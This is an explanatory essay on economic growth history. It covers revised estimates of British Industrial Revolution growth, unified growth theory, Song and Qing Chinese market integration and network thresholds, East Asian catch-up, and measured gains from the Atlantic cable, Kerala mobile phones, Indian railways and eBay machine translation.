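
Antràs and Voth (2003) explain in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution* that two errors had inflated the old figures. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to adjust incomes for inflation, and an earlier index of industrial production had given cotton too much weight. An industry's weight matters a great deal when it is growing much faster than the rest. If cotton output grows by 8% a year and the rest of industry by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 2.4%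 when cotton makes up a fifth of it, but by only 1.35% when cotton makes up a twentieth.

The economic historian Peter Temin disputed the lower figures. He argued that if only a few industries such as cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have imported most other manufactures, but it kept exporting them. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which Britain could export these goods even if progress was slow and concentrated in a few industries, though the model has some puzzling implications.

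Antràs and Voth measured productivity growth from records of incomes instead of quantities of cloth and iron. Everything an economy produces ends up as somebody's income, so if output grows faster than inputs, then wages, rents and returns on capital must on average rise faster than prices. They too found slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. Their method still depends on price indices that nobody fully trusts, but their finding makes a return to the old figures unlikely.

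### Half a century at a time

*British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs the national accounts from farm records, trade duties, lists of blast furnaces and counts of book titles. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives the annual growth rates for England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person |
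|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1300s | 0.0% | 0.3% | −0.3% |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| 1350s–1400s | −0.3% | −1.1% | 0.8% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.1% | −0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.5% | 0.7% | −0.1% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.4% | 0.5% | −0.1% |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
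| 1800s–1850s | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1850s–1870 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

(Because of rounding, the columns do not always add up. The last output figure is the sum of the other two, since Broadberry's table prints 0.12, evidently a slip.)

During England's Industrial Revolution, population and income per person both kept rising, which was new. Output per person had grown slightly faster after the Black Death reached England in 1348 than it did at the height of the Industrial Revolution. But the population was shrinking after the plague, which left more land for each survivor, and that kind of growth soon runs out. After 1750, total output growth rose from 0.5% a year to 1.2% and then 2.1%, and each step took about half a century. This is a growth effect, since the rate rose and stayed up, but the increase can't be dated to a single decade.

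The change was sharper in industry. By Broadberry's figures, industrial output grew by 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1759, 1.5% from 1759 to 1801, and 3.0% over the next fifty years. Growth in output per industrial worker rose from 0.3% to 1.2% a year, while growth in output per farm worker slowed to 0.1%. Crafts also found in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* that industry was already larger in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier work had assumed. The industrial workforce must therefore have grown more slowly, and output per worker faster, than the revisions of the 1980s implied.

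Broadberry thinks average growth rose during the Industrial Revolution mainly because the economy shrank less often, rather than because it grew faster in good years. Suppose, for example, that income rises by 2% in every good year and falls by 2% in every bad one. If 45 years in a hundred are bad, average growth is 0.2% a year. If only 25 are bad, it is 1.0%, even though the good years are no better.

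### A start in 1600

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, worked out productivity from just two long records, wages and population. Their simplest equation is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers and a productivity, all in logarithms, and φ is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. The number α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. The Black Death offers a way to estimate it, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. (They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages.)

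With α at 0.70, doubling the workforce cuts wages by 38%. If the workforce doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%.

Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity grew little in between. After that, population and wages rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

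The starting date of 1600 is uncertain. The simple model gives only a 60% probability that growth began before 1640, although the fuller models strongly favour 1600. All of the models allow exactly one change in the growth rate between 1550 and 1800 and fix another in 1810, so a gradual rise over two centuries would appear as two steps. The simple model's average growth rates do rise gradually, from 3.2% a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810.

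These results seem to clash with the national accounts, in which income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. An increase in days worked may explain part of the difference. Bouscasse and colleagues cite estimates that days worked fell sharply after the Black Death and recovered by the early seventeenth century. Yearly incomes could then have held up while daily wages fell. When they allowed for these changes in days worked, they still found that growth began around 1600.

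The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model.

| Productivity growth per decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Land also allowed to matter less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Wages also rose, though they should have collapsed if land had mattered as much as before. The first two models can explain this only with enormous productivity growth. In the third, which uses data on rents, land's weight in production fell by about half, because rents rose only modestly. Before coal, nearly all energy came from food, fodder and firewood, all of which need land. By 1850 England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and coal supplied 92% of it.

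The size of the break in 1810 therefore depends partly on whether one counts the escape from land as productivity growth or as something separate. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one can do either. In both cases, output grew faster largely because land limited it less.

The same model shows why the decline in land's importance mattered so much for living standards. When land is scarce, steady productivity growth makes people richer only up to a point, because population grows until it cancels further gains. If land had remained as important as it once was, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have quadrupled wages, which would then have stopped rising. With land's importance at its 1860 level, the same growth would have raised them 19-fold. Wages take more than a century to get halfway to their new level, so a boom of a hundred years or more doesn't prove that an economy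 has escaped this limit.

### How slow change can produce a jump

Unified growth theory tries to derive the long stagnation, the acceleration and modern growth from one set of equations, without an outside shock to start the acceleration. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) adds schooling to Kremer's loop between population and technology. Children can learn what they need from their parents when techniques hardly change, but rapid change makes it worthwhile to get an education that helps people adapt. Educated people then improve technology faster.

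A toy version, much simpler than theirs, shows how this produces a jump. Let g be the rate of technical progress in percent per decade, p the part of it that comes from the size of the population, and e the amount of schooling, from 0 to 1:

g = p + 1.5e

Each generation sets its schooling at the previous generation's progress, g, minus 1, but never below 0 or above 1. While p is below 1, nobody goes to school and progress equals p. Population can grow for thousands of years, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99, and progress speeds up only in proportion. Once p reaches 1.01, a little schooling pays, which speeds up progress and makes more schooling worthwhile. Even if p stays at 1.01, progress reaches 1.13 after four generations, 1.49 after seven and 2.51 after ten, when schooling is at its maximum.

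A 2% rise in p thus makes progress two and a half times as fast. The slow state had been stable, meaning that the economy returned to it after every disturbance, until slightly faster population growth made it disappear. The change is sudden on the scale of human history, but it would take about 250 years, with two thirds of the gain in the last three generations.

In the full theory, parents also choose how many children to have. At first, better technology raises both incomes and population growth. After the demographic transition, population growth stops absorbing the gains. The intermediate stage, before this transition, fits Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century well, when population growth absorbed about two thirds of output growth.

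### Luck, law or schooling

If a chance invention had started modern growth, productivity should have been flat beforehand and risen as the invention spread. Steam power, the obvious candidate, spread too late. Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. Water power long remained cheaper for most users. He estimated that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, and 0.24 points a year in the next thirty years, mostly because of railways. Coal already supplied half of England's energy in 1700, so burning it for heat probably did much to relieve the pressure on land before steam engines did. A series of lucky inventions is harder to rule out, but an explanation that needs many of them depends less on luck.

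If a change in institutions set off England's growth, growth should have sped up soon after the rules changed. The usual candidate is the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and, on one influential view, made property secure. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate in their simple model that productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and they find no sharp increase afterwards. The new regime therefore cannot have started the growth, though it may have helped to sustain it. Their dating fits earlier developments better, including printing, the sale of monastery lands and expanding overseas trade, but several of these happened at about the same time, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

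Unified growth theory predicts that technical progress speeds up first, then schooling spreads, and then families get smaller. Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, argues that basic education became essential once technology passed a threshold during the Industrial Revolution. In Broadberry's accounts, rising skills per person added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth from the 1690s to the 1830s, and 0.30 points from then until the 1860s. The order is right, but schooling contributed almost nothing to the first acceleration, so the theory is better at explaining why growth lasted than why it began.

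Feedback between other kinds of knowledge might fill the gap. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) uses English publications to track knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things. Both grew slowly after 1700 and much faster by mid-century, and practical knowledge sped up more. But the main analysis leaves out everything before 1650, so it cannot test for a start around 1600.

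A more general worry is that a theory designed to produce stagnation, transition and growth will fit almost any history that contains all three. In *Galor’s Unified Growth Theory*, a largely favourable review, Collins is sceptical of such models because they are "potentially trying to explain too much". The first industrial revolution happened only once, so English data alone will probably never settle the question.

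### Ten percent a year

Countries that industrialised later took much less time to do it. According to national accounts, the fastest sustained growth in large economies was in East Asia.

| Economy | Fast period | Average annual growth | Best year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–1973 | 9% | 13% |
| South Korea | 1963–1996 | 9–10% | 15% |
| Taiwan | 1963–1996 | 9% | 14% |
| China | 1978–2010 | 10% | 15% |

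China's official annual growth figures may be a percentage point or two too high. They imply that output grew 20-fold in 32 years, while Britain's grew about ninefold in the 170 years to 1870. Even in the best years, growth fell short of Nordhaus's 20% threshold. Very small countries can grow faster for a while. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, averaged growth of more than 40% a year from 2022 to 2024 as foreign companies opened its offshore oilfields.

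Much of this speed came from starting behind. A poor country can buy machines that other countries spent a century improving, and learn from those countries' mistakes. If the leader's output per person grows by 2% a year, a country that starts at a tenth of the leader's level must grow by nearly 8% a year per person to reach seven tenths of it in 35 years. The extra growth ends once the gap closes, so catching up is a very large level effect spread over decades. Japan's growth fell to about 4% a year after 1973 and to about 1% after 1990, and growth in South Korea and Taiwan has also slowed a great deal.

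Western Europe had a milder version of this catch-up. Between 1950 and 1973, output per hour grew by 5.8% a year in West Germany, 4.8% in France and 3.7% in Britain, according to Crafts (2019). Britain started ahead of the other two but had fallen behind both by 1973. Crafts partly blames British policy for the slower growth, but also notes that West Germany and France had more room to catch up, war damage to repair and more farm workers to move into better-paid jobs.

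Adding capital also raises growth most at the start, when a country has little of it. If a country invests 35% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, its capital stock grows by 30% a year when it is worth one year's output, but by under 7% when it is worth three years' output. If capital earns a third of income, this adds 10 percentage points to annual output growth in the first case and about 2 in the second.

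In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), the economist Alwyn Young measured how much of East Asia's growth came from adding machines, workers and schooling. South Korean output outside farming grew by about 10% a year from 1966 to 1990, but productivity grew by only 1.7%. The additions accounted for the rest. Productivity growth of 1.7% a year for a quarter of a century is good, but several Western countries have matched it. A country at the technological frontier can't rely on these one-off gains for long, so it has to invent new technology to keep growing.

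### How fast a country can be rebuilt

The share of South Korean workers in farming fell from about 63% in 1963 to about 18% in 1990. Britain's share, in Broadberry's figures, fell from 39% in 1700 to 12% in 1911, a smaller drop that took almost eight times as long. Germany's fell from 24% in 1950 to 7% in 1973.

Cities can grow just as quickly. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, or about 1.4% a year, which was very fast for the time. The county that became Shenzhen, in southern China, grew from roughly 300,000 people in 1979 to over 10 million in 2010, or about 12% a year. Heavy industry can expand even faster. China's steel output was already among the largest in the world in 2000, and it rose fivefold by 2010, or about 17% a year.

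These rates are the best evidence we have of how fast people can build at scale when they already know what to build, though none of them is a physical maximum. They also depended on the rest of the world. South Korea bought foreign machinery and sold its goods abroad, and China imported much of its iron ore. If the whole world tried to grow at 10% a year, it would have to expand mines, machine makers and markets at the same time.

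People were probably harder to change than buildings. Much of the shift out of farming came from farmers' children taking jobs in the cities rather than from farmers retraining. A child who starts school when a steelworks opens will not be ready to work there for at least ten years.

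## Song China's waterways: when cheaper trade tips an economy

In unified growth theory, slow population growth eventually makes schooling worthwhile, which tips an economy into much faster progress. Cheaper trade might also tip an economy. In *The dynamics of Smithian growth*, Kelly (1997) proved that a gradual improvement in transport can make growth from specialisation accelerate suddenly.

Smithian growth takes its name from Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. A village of 50 families can't keep a locksmith busy, but a region of 50,000 families can keep hundreds busy. Specialists get more practice and waste less time switching between jobs, so connecting villages raises output even if nobody invents anything.

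In Kelly's model, an economy with few transport links consists of isolated local markets, and people specialise little. Past a critical density of links, these markets begin to merge into one that spans the whole economy, and this can happen even if the number of links rises at a steady pace throughout.

### Tying towns together at random

The simplest version of this threshold comes from random graphs, which are networks whose links form at random. An article from WEKU (2011), an American public radio station, illustrates it with many buttons scattered on a floor. Someone ties random pairs together with thread and occasionally lifts a button to see how many others come up with it. For a long time only a few do, but then a handful of extra threads joins most of the medium-sized clusters into a giant one.

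To see where this happens, we can start from one town and follow its links outward. If towns have c links on average, each step reaches about c times as many new towns as the last. If c is 0.8, a typical town's cluster contains 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 towns, however large the country is. If c is above 1, the chain can go on growing until it runs out of new towns. *Low-temperature behaviour of social and economic networks* notes that a giant cluster appears among N towns once the chance of a link between any two reaches about 1/N, which is the same threshold.

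The size of the giant cluster follows from a short equation. Let S be its share of all towns. A town stays outside only if none of its links leads into the cluster, which has probability e^(−cS), so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. Above 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the cluster's actual size.

| Average links per town | Links among 1,000 towns | Share of towns in the giant cluster | Share of all pairs of towns that it connects |
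|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 600 | 31% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 80% | 63% |

(The shares are for very large networks. Among only 1,000 towns with 0.8 links each, the largest cluster would usually have a few dozen towns.)

The first 400 links have almost no effect, but the next 200 connect nearly a third of the country. Returns then fall, since a third link per town would raise the share only from 80% to 94%. The cluster's share starts at zero and climbs very steeply. WEKU's article calls this change a "first order" transition, but that would mean the cluster jumps to a large size at once.

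### Towns on a map

In Kelly's network, a town is more likely to link to its neighbours than to distant towns. This raises the threshold, because a town's neighbours are often each other's neighbours too, so many links join towns that are already connected. If every town trades with all others within a fixed distance, the giant cluster appears at about 4.5 links per town instead of 1.

In a later paper, *Technological Progress under Learning by Imitation*, Kelly simulated 1,024 cities scattered over a square. The chance of a link between two cities falls with distance and rises with the volume of trade. When trade between cities one unit apart rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the largest cluster grew from about a tenth of all cities to four fifths. In his formula, the average number of links roughly doubles over that range, from 1.3 to 2.5, because more trade also brings more distant cities within reach.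 Some of the sudden growth therefore comes from how he turns trade into links, and the rest from the threshold.

In these networks, nobody chooses where the links go. Ioannides (2015), in *Random Graphs and Social Networks*, objects that ordinary random graphs treat every link as independent, although real contacts depend on one another. Choice can remove the threshold altogether. If a government builds a single canal network and always extends it to one more town, the market grows in proportion to the number of links. Among 1,000 towns, 400 links connect 40% of them, 600 connect 60%, and 999 connect them all.

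Buyers' choice of supplier can also make the change more abrupt. In *Hysteretic percolation from locally optimal individual decisions* (2017), buyers pick whichever supplier is cheapest, including transport. Several large markets could emerge in different parts of the world when sea transport cost five times as much as land transport, but one large market formed in a single cascade when it cost a fifth as much. Economies of scale drive the cascade, because a supplier with more customers can charge less and so attract even more. *The winner takes it all* (2019) reports that the stronger these economies are, the more sudden the switch to a global market becomes. The process is "hysteretic" because once a supplier is large and cheap, its market can survive a rise in transport costs to a level that would have stopped it from forming.

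### The Song boom

Kelly tested his model on Song dynasty China (960–1279). Historians broadly agreed that China had an economic revolution in this period, driven by commerce along a national network of waterways. On Kelly's account, growth should have picked up once the waterways joined regional markets. In his later paper, he writes that innovation surged as this national market emerged.

Water transport mattered because moving grain by land was so expensive. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, cites an estimate that land transport in China used up rice worth 6–7% of the load every day. At that rate, a ten-day journey used up half the load or more. Water transport was far cheaper, and it was improving. In 984 a Song official built the first known pound lock, a chamber with a gate at each end, which spared crews from hauling boats over ramps.

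China's population grew from about 50 million in 742 to 100 million by 1100, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Medieval Chinese Economic Revolution, 800–1100*. The chapter also describes farmers shifting from growing food only for themselves to producing for the market. Wet-field rice farming also spread across central and southern China, so more food would have supported more people even without better trade.

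A doubling in 358 years is growth of only 0.2% a year. Much of that growth may have come in a shorter burst, but nothing suggests rates like those of industrial England. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, argues that Song China did begin an economic revolution, nearly a millennium before England. He classes it as "premodern", meaning that it did not rest on science and output per person grew slowly.

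Canals alone don't easily explain the timing of Song growth. The Sui dynasty had completed the Grand Canal, which connected the Yangzi region with the north, by about 610, some 350 years before the Song came to power. It is plausible that one long canal added few links per town, and that the economy needed many local branches before it could tip. But without a count of links in each century, one could place the threshold wherever growth started.

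It is also unclear how much of this market traders built. Much of the canal traffic was tax rice for the capital and the army. In *Economic restructuring and demographic growth*, Deng and Zheng (2015) attribute important changes in the economy between 960 and 1127 to the state and dispute common explanations of the boom. If officials planned the main routes, the canal network may have grown more like the government's single network described above than like threads tied between random buttons. The Song case therefore supports the claim of a sharp threshold less well than the claim that larger markets raise output.

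Kelly's other examples have the same weakness. He notes that in the nineteenth-century United States, patenting rose near the Erie Canal after it opened. This is probably better evidence than the Song boom because it concerns specific places near one canal, but a smooth effect of market size would also produce the rise in patenting.

### A market that came apart

Historians know much more about Chinese markets under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) than under the Song, because Qing officials regularly reported grain prices to the emperor. Grain prices in isolated regions follow the local weather, but when two regions trade freely, a poor harvest in one draws in grain from the other and their prices move together.

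Keller and Shiue (2004), in *Market Integration and Economic Development*, compared rice prices in 12 provinces in 1723–1735 and 1986–1993. In the later period, local prices moved almost one for one with prices elsewhere. But markets were already significantly integrated in the early eighteenth century, over distances up to about 700 kilometres. Provinces with better-integrated markets in the 1720s also tended to be richer in the 1990s. With only 12 provinces, this correlation may simply reflect lasting advantages such as rivers and a coast.

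China thus had large connected markets decades before Britain industrialised, but no industrial revolution followed. *From Divergence to Convergence* (Brandt, Ma and Rawski, 2013) reports that China's population tripled in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries with no sign of falling income per person. That population growth, about 0.5% a year, was a real achievement, but living standards did not rise with it.

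Chinese markets then became less integrated. Daniel Bernhofen and three co-authors, who wrote the VoxEU article, studied monthly prices from up to 221 Chinese prefectures between 1740 and 1820 and measured how long price shocks took to fade by half. In the 1740s Chinese markets were about as well integrated as European ones. By the end of the century they were far behind, and integration had fallen most steeply in the advanced Yangzi delta. *Sources of Market Disintegration*, another paper from the same research, reports that by the early nineteenth century statistical tests could no longer rule out fragmented markets. Earlier work by Shiue and Keller had found southern China's markets comparable to Europe's on the eve of industrialisation, but it did not track how integration changed over the period.

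Bernhofen and his colleagues suggest several causes without testing them against each other. Growing populations in the interior ate grain that they had once sold to the coast. Dykes and canals deteriorated, transport technology hardly improved, and the state had less money to invest. Local officials also kept grain in their own areas to prevent unrest.

In Kelly's later model, population growth increases trade, which creates more links between markets. In Qing China, population growth apparently left less grain to trade and so helped to separate markets, which fits poorly with his mechanism.

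### When it pays to specialise

Markets can also tip because people change what they do when trade gets cheap enough. *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth* (Yang and Borland, 1991) models people who weigh the gains from specialising against the costs of trading. A simplified version with two goods, food and cloth, shows how such a model can produce a jump.

Suppose that spending a share s of one's time on a good produces s^1.5 units of it, so people produce more by specializing. The value of a person's goods is the amount of food multiplied by the amount of cloth. A self-sufficient person who splits his time equally makes about 0.35 units of each, worth 0.125. A specialist makes 1 unit of one good, keeps half and swaps the other half, but only a fraction k of what he buys arrives. He then has 0.5 units of one good and 0.5k of the other, worth 0.25k.

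Specialising is therefore better whenever k is above 0.5. As k passes that point, trade jumps from nothing to half of everything people make, and production rises by 41%. Yet people are hardly better off at first, because transport losses absorb almost the whole gain. Their welfare improves only as k rises further. When trade is free, they have 0.5 of each good, 41% more than when they were self-sufficient. A sudden change in how an economy works can therefore bring only a gradual change in welfare.

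The jump in welfare is larger if people are slow to coordinate. Nobody can specialise alone, because they would have no one to trade with. If everyone stays self-sufficient until k reaches 0.8 and then switches together, they immediately gain the equivalent of 26% more of both goods. In Yang and Borland's full model, people also get better at what they practise, so the advantage of specialising grows and can eventually outweigh an unchanged trading cost.

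*Discovering Artificial Economics* (Batten, 1999) describes a similar switch in the mathematician Alistair Mees's model of medieval Europe. An isolated region needs both farmers and city merchants, because whichever group is scarce earns more. When safer routes let merchants sell far away, this balance weakens and then disappears, and everyone moves to the city. Batten admits that this is an exaggeration, since farming around the great trading centres never died out.

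Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, doubted that the size of the market is usually what holds specialisation back. They pointed instead to the cost of coordinating specialists, who may misunderstand, delay or cheat one another, and to how much general knowledge people have. As a simple example, let a team of n specialists produce, per worker,

n^0.5 − λn

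where λ is the cost of coordination. If λ is 0.1, the best team has 25 people and each produces 2.5. Halving λ to 0.05 raises the best size to 100 and output to 5 each. Cheaper coordination has a large effect here, but there is no threshold, because output rises smoothly as λ falls. If the market contains only 100 specialists, reducing λ all the way to zero would at most double output again, to 10. From then on market size is the limit, as Smith said.

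Becker and Murphy's model probably describes a modern city better than Kelly's does. A surgeon in London has access to other specialists, but working with them takes time and effort.

### What happens after the markets join

Specialisation on its own raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose output per person rises by 5% whenever the market a town can reach doubles in size. In the random network of 1,000 towns, raising the average number of links per town from 0.8 to 2 expands a typical market from 5 towns to about 800, a little over seven doublings, so output per person rises by 43%. Connecting the remaining 200 towns adds less than 2%, after which specialisation can add no more growth.

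The threshold is also sudden only relative to the number of links, so how quickly an economy crosses it depends on how fast links grow. If links increase by 0.5% a year, going from 0.8 per town to 2 takes about 180 years, and the 43% gain adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If they increase ten times as fast, as AI agents might make possible, the same gain adds about 2 points a year for 18 years. That would look like a dramatic break for a while but still be far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth.

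For growth to stay higher, the joined market has to produce new ideas faster. Kelly's imitation model provides a way for this to happen. Each generation copies the most skilled person it knows, usually imperfectly. In a larger network, it is more likely that someone will surpass the teacher, and everyone in the next generation can then learn from that person. Skill grows per generation by

σ(1.482·√(ln N) − 0.624) − μ

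where N is the number of innovators in the network, μ is how much learners fall short on average, and σ is how much they vary. If μ is 30% and σ is 10%, growth depends on the size of the network as follows.

| Innovators in the network | Growth in skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 300 | −0.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 8,000 | 8.2% |
| 64,000 | 13.1% |

When small networks merge into one eight times as large, growth can triple, but the next eightfold increase helps less. In a network of fewer than about 395 people, skills are lost faster than learners improve on them, so a network that breaks up can lose skills it once had. Kelly suggests that heavy taxes could set off such a collapse by driving people out of the cities, which leaves fewer taxpayers to support the army and raises taxes further.

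Whether the higher growth lasts depends on whether innovation gets harder as technology advances. Kelly accepts that it may, because advanced techniques may be harder to copy and people may make the easiest discoveries first. With 8,000 innovators, growth stops once μ has risen from 30% to 38%. The merger then has only a level effect, as in Jones's idea production function, though the effect is large and may take many generations to appear in full.

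Delventhal (2017), in *The Globe as a Network*, built a model in which crossing a threshold does lead to lasting growth. He divided the world's habitable land into 2,249 squares and worked out the cheapest route between each pair. Above a critical level of transport costs, population growth uses up every gain and the world stagnates. Below it, people move out of farming, ideas spread faster, and population and income keep growing. He started the model in the year 1000 and gradually cut transport costs in line with historical evidence. Growth accelerated slowly for 800 years, then took off abruptly after 1800, with Europe in the lead.

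Delventhal's model is the best demonstration that gradually cheaper transport could produce something like the Industrial Revolution. It accounts for 44% of the variation in income per person between regions in 1800. But it predicts too little growth in North America and Australasia after 1800, and too much catching up by poorer regions in the twentieth century. Delventhal also takes the fall in transport costs as given, although railways and steamships were partly products of the growth that the model uses them to explain.

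Denser supply networks might sustain growth in another way. Acemoglu and Azar model firms that choose which other products to use as inputs. In an economy with ten products, each can be made from any of 512 combinations of the other nine. An eleventh product doubles that to 1,024. An industry that finds a cheaper combination also lowers costs for its customers. But somebody has to keep inventing new products, and most combinations are presumably useless.

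### Another threshold in a connected economy

Kelly argues that an economy can take off more than once. Canals and railways joined towns into national markets in the first half of the nineteenth century. Steamships and telegraphs then joined countries into an international market in the same way. Advanced technologies may also need closer contact than simple ones, so their networks would join up later, when trade is even cheaper.

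But each new takeoff requires a network that is still fragmented. In a random network with ten links per town, only about one town in 22,000 lies outside the giant cluster, so doubling the number of links would connect almost no new towns. Modern supply chains seem to be well past this point. Acemoglu and Azar report that ExxonMobil buys from 65 suppliers in 20 sectors, while Venezuela's state oil company, in a much poorer economy, has 16 suppliers in nine. Even 16 is far above the network threshold. Both companies are unusually large. Millions of small firms and individuals have fewer contacts, but most can already reach the wider economy through a shop, a bank or a wholesaler. Cheaper trade could still help them a great deal, but the gain would be the smooth kind that Becker and Murphy describe.

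A connected economy might instead have a threshold in innovation. *Linkages, Thresholds, and Development* (Kelly 2001) models development as a chain in which each new product may make more complex ones possible. If the probability of a follow-up is below a critical value, development gradually stops, however well people can trade what they already make. Lower transaction costs would push an economy over this threshold only if they made follow-up inventions more likely, for example by helping an inventor find an engineer who can solve a problem.

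## Telegraphs, phones and online trade: measured falls in transaction costs

Economists can measure the effects of telegraphs, phones and online trade because they have prices, shipping records or sales data from before and after each change. Historians can only guess how far the waterways of Song China lowered the cost of arranging a trade, because nobody recorded that cost.

### The Atlantic cable

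On 28 July 1866, the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic began to carry messages. Until then, news between Britain and the United States had travelled by steamship. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) used newspapers from New York and Liverpool to reconstruct the cotton trade between the two ports on 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after.

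| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the latest news (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Variance of that difference | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

Merchants bought cotton in New York and sold it to British mills weeks later, so they had to guess what demand would be when the cotton arrived. When their news was old, they underestimated high demand and shipped too little. They also overestimated low demand, but exporting was unprofitable then anyway. Fresher news raised exports when demand was high without lowering them when it was low, so average exports rose.

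Merchants could hardly have planned for the cable, because it was the fifth attempt in almost ten years and an earlier one had worked so briefly that a Boston newspaper asked whether it had been a "humbug". The American Civil War complicates the comparison more seriously. It had ended only three months before Steinwender's data begin, and in both years the cotton harvest was about half its pre-war size. After she allowed for changes in supply and transport costs, the average price difference still fell by about the same amount.

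Her best evidence comes from smaller delays. Some steamships crossed faster than others before 1866, and the cable sometimes broke down afterwards. Within each year, the price difference varied more when the news was older, and the war can't easily explain that pattern.

Steinwender estimates that the cable brought a gain worth 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from shipping cotton at better times and the rest from shipping more. Although this is a large gain for one cable, it is small relative to a whole economy. If cotton exports had been worth 5% of American output, for example, the gain would have been 0.4% of output, or about ten weeks of growth at 2% a year.

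### Sardines in Kerala

Cotton keeps for months, so merchants can partly make up for bad information by storing it, but fresh fish spoils quickly. On 14 January 1997, 11 fishermen at one beach in Kerala, in southern India, threw away their catch while 27 buyers within 15 kilometres would have taken it. On average, 5–8% of the catch went to waste.

Mobile phones reached Kerala's coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, could compare places with coverage to places still without it. Fishermen began phoning around for prices while still at sea. In 1996 almost no boats sold outside their home market, and by 2001 perhaps a third did on any given day, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Price differences between beaches shrank sharply and waste disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% on average, while consumers paid about 4% less.

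Jensen found that prices converged "within a few weeks" of the phones' arrival, according to course notes from the University of Michigan. But eliminating waste of 5–8% raises the amount of fish sold by only 5–9%, and it can happen only once.

Critics of this famous study have attacked its methods and cited research with contrary results. It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere, because the study examined about the most favourable case for phones, in which a perishable good was sold in many small markets along one coast and there was no other way to learn prices.

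### Railways across colonial India

Railways mainly lower the cost of moving goods, which is not strictly a transaction cost. They are still a useful comparison because they also enable worthwhile trades that used to be too expensive, and because economists can follow their effects for decades.

Before the railways, steers pulled much of India's freight at about 20 miles a day. By 1930 the country had more than 40,000 miles of track, and goods could travel about 400 miles a day. Using colonial records, Donaldson (2018) found in *Railroads of the Raj* that the railways narrowed price gaps between regions and increased trade. Real agricultural income rose by 16% where the railway arrived, as MIT News reports.

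The colonial government may have sent railways to places that were about to prosper anyway. To check, Donaldson (2010) looked at more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that officials had approved but never built, and found no such gain along them. He also used a trade model to calculate how much each district should have gained purely from trading more. These predicted gains accounted for virtually all of the measured rise in income, so any extra effect on local innovation was probably small.

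A gain of 16% equals about seven years of growth at 2%. Spread over half a century, it adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Railways may also have protected people from famine by bringing in grain after a failed monsoon, but Donaldson (2014) did not cover year-to-year swings in income.

### Translation on eBay

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay began to translate searches and listings automatically for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) measured the effect on American exports on the site. They estimated an increase of 17.5% in the working paper but 10.9% in the published version, so the exact size depends a good deal on the method. eBay supplied the data, and at least one of the researchers disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.

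Even the lower figure is large for a piece of software. In MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compares it to making the world 26% smaller. But some of the new sales may have replaced purchases from other websites or local shops, so total trade probably rose by less.

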